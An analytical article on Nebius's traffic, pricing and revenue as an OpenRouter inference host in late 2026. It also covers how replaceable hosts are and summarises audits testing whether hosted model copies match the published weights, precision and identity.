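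The nine models that Vantage lists for Nebius that day are all Chinese, and they account for nearly all of its tokens. If the list is complete, the American models that make up a third of Nebius's catalogue on OpenRouter had almost no traffic there. The Chinese share is lower across OpenRouter as a whole. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, put Chinese open models at just over half of all usage.

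### Was it a price cut?

A price cut may have caused the jump. On 5 November Nebius charged 30 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash 1017. By 27 November it had cut both prices by 40 percent, to 18 and 72 cents. Under OpenRouter's default rule, a cut of that size multiplies a host's weight by about 2.8 if its rivals keep their prices.

The billings suggest that this model was behind the first jump. Between 17 and 18 November, Nebius gained 550 billion tokens but only $12,600 in estimated billings, or 2.3 cents per million extra tokens, which is almost exactly the average for V4.1 Flash 1017. Between 18 and 24 November, each extra million tokens brought in about 48 cents, which matches Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the later growth probably came from that model.

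The price cut is unlikely to explain all of the growth. Nebius's traffic grew elevenfold in two days, far more than its larger weight would produce, although it would also have gained ":floor" requests if the cut made it the cheapest host. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same on both dates. It's also unclear which day Nebius cut the Flash price. The same pattern would appear if a large customer began requesting Nebius by name, or if new GPUs let Nebius accept more requests. Nebius does not appear to have given a reason.

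Part of the later rise in Nebius's share came from a fall in total traffic. Nebius processed fewer tokens on 27 November than on 18 November, but its share was higher. Tencent, one of the largest hosts, lost 81 percent of its OpenRouter traffic in the week to 27 November.

Even after the jump, OpenRouter brought in very little of Nebius's revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026), Nebius's third-quarter revenue was $980.8 million, or about $10.7 million a day. The $65,100 is 0.6 percent of that daily figure. Vantage's daily estimates for the third quarter add up to about $100,000, or 0.01 percent of the quarter's revenue.

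However, OpenRouter traffic is only part of Nebius's inference business. Vantage's figures exclude requests that customers send directly to Nebius and all traffic on dedicated endpoints. Prosus's peak of 200 billion tokens a day alone exceeds what Nebius handled on OpenRouter on any day before 18 November.

### How easily other hosts could replace Nebius

If Nebius had left OpenRouter in late November, most of its users there could have kept the same models. DeepSeek serves V4.1 Flash 1017 itself, and on 27 November it processed 14 times as many tokens on OpenRouter across all its models as Nebius did for V4.1 Flash 1017 alone. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) counted 15 OpenRouter endpoints for the older DeepSeek V4 Flash in October. OpenRouter would have automatically rerouted most requests to other hosts, and developers who had not required Nebius might not have noticed.

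They might not have paid more either. On 27 November Nebius charged 24 cents for input and 96 cents for output on the September version of V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* has listed a host at 19.5 cents for input and 66 cents for output.

Hosts can also grow very quickly. Nebius was about fiftieth by tokens when Vantage ranked hosts on 26 August, and it was eleventh by 27 November. Over the same period, Wafer, another host, grew from 29 billion tokens a day to 1.88 trillion. InferenceNet had no recorded traffic in August but processed more tokens than Nebius in late November.

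None of this shows whether the 550 billion tokens that Nebius gained on 18 November were new use or came from other hosts. The price cut could have encouraged some new use. It reduced the cost of turning a 10,000-token document into a 1,000-token summary on V4.1 Flash 1017 from 0.42 cents to 0.25 cents. The old price would have deterred few people from requesting one summary, but an agent that makes thousands of requests might run for longer at the new price.

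Nebius does more to widen access when a model has few hosts. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, DeepSeek replaced the September version of the model on its own service on 17 October, but other hosts continued to offer the September version. vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, recommends the September weights for reproducing earlier results. Nebius processed 22 billion tokens with this version on 27 November, but that was only 3.5 percent of Nebius's traffic, and Nebius was not the only host. Vantage's list of nine models does not include Nemotron 3 Nano, for which Nebius may be the only host on OpenRouter.

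Users gain a good deal from having many hosts, even if they could do without any one of them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, May 2026) analyses request logs, prices and speed measurements from the last quarter of 2025, taken from AI Ping, a Chinese routing service that listed 29 providers, 23 of which served DeepSeek-V3/R1. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts cost 4,577 yuan, 38 percent less than the 7,355 yuan at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised average speed by about 90 percent. Several members of the team work for AI Ping, which has an interest in such results, and the team did not check whether the cheaper or faster answers were as good.

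### Does a hosted copy behave like the published model?

One host can fully replace another only if their copies of a model behave alike. Li and colleagues found that most prices for popular models were close to the developer's own, usually within 5 percent, but that speed, reliability and maximum input length varied much more. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from under 0.3 percent to nearly 5 percent, depending on the host. Some hosts returned empty answers with a success code. The study did not single out Nebius or test whether hosts were running the published weights.

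Kimi K2 0905 performed poorly on Nebius in a test by its developer, Moonshot AI. The test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, checks whether a hosted Kimi K2 model calls outside tools, such as a search function, when it should. Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from its own service. On 15 November 2025, the model made 644 tool calls on Nebius and 1,274 on Moonshot's service.

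Moonshot's main score combines precision, the share of the host's tool calls that also occurred on Moonshot's service, with recall, the share of the calls on Moonshot's service that also occurred on the host:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nebius scored 50.6 percent, the lowest in the table. A perfect score is unrealistic because the model chooses its words partly at random. Moonshot's own service averaged about 84 percent in repeated runs, and Moonshot considers anything above 80 percent acceptable. Given the numbers of expected and actual calls, Nebius's score implies that about 485 calls matched, so the model on Nebius missed more than 60 percent of the expected calls and made roughly 160 unexpected ones. An agent that misses calls might answer from memory when it should have run a search.

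When the model on Nebius did call a tool, 84 percent of the calls had the correct format, a higher share than on four other hosts, including Together AI at 72 percent. Nebius had a similarity score of 70 percent in an earlier round, summarised in SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, although Moonshot may have calculated that score differently. AtlasCloud scored 49 percent in that round and above 80 percent in November, so a host may be able to fix such problems within weeks or months.

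Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, but it has published its code and half of the test requests, so Nebius or a customer could check the result. The test is more than a year old and covers one model, so it provides little evidence of how faithfully Nebius serves Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accounts for most of Nebius's estimated billings on OpenRouter.

A low score can have innocent causes, so it does not show that Nebius substituted another model or secretly lowered its precision. Moonshot's advice to hosts lists causes such as outdated software, wrongly formatted labels on earlier tool calls, and no mechanism to enforce the required output format. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, also got results very different from Moonshot's at first, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

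### Audits of precision and identity

Lower precision is hard to detect by comparing texts, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a more sensitive test and tried it on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each host 2,000 prompts and set the model to choose the most likely token every time. They then ran the answers through their own 16-bit copy and scored each token:

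score = logit of the copy's preferred token − logit of the host's token

A model assigns each possible next token a number, called a logit, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. The score is zero if the copy would have chosen the same token as the host, and it rises the more strongly the copy favors a different one. The team averaged the scores over about 500,000 tokens per host and compared the averages with those of its own lower-precision copies.

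Groq's score was close to that of the 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which is the precision it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. Nebius was not among the five hosts tested, but a customer could use the same method to check the precision that Nebius declares for each model.

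Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, also found measurable differences at all six of the outside hosts of DeepSeek models they tested, which again did not include Nebius. They sent each host 600 one-token requests, spread over 12 prompts, and compared the frequency of each answer with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service. A second check of DeepSeek's service showed no measurable difference. The hosts' differences had little connection with accuracy on a test of hard science questions, so many users might never notice them. The researchers note that their test cannot identify the cause of a difference. They work at Tencent, which is itself a host.

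Outright substitution of a different model seems to be much rarer. For an audit in October 2026, Parikh tested 104 OpenRouter endpoints for 14 open-weight models. He asked each endpoint 96 simple questions, such as "Name a color", four times each. Models differ in how often they give each one-word answer, so the answers can help identify the model. Of the 96 endpoints Parikh could score, 92 matched the model they were supposed to be running.

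One of the four exceptions was probably Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off. Two remain unexplained, including a Mistral model served by Mistral itself. The fourth endpoint was supposed to run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers and billed token counts matched those of Google's Gemma 4. The host replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release and did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

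Because Parikh names no outside host in the text, these results can't be used to judge Nebius, but they show that settings can vary under a single model name. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on nearly every request, three never did, and one did on 38 percent. Developers who let OpenRouter choose the host can get any of these, or even the wrong model. When Parikh requested Llama 4 Maverick ten times without naming a host, four requests went to the endpoint running Gemma 4. Specifying one host removes this variation but leaves the developer dependent on that host's copy. Checking a copy is cheap, at least for outright substitution, since the entire audit cost $7.20.
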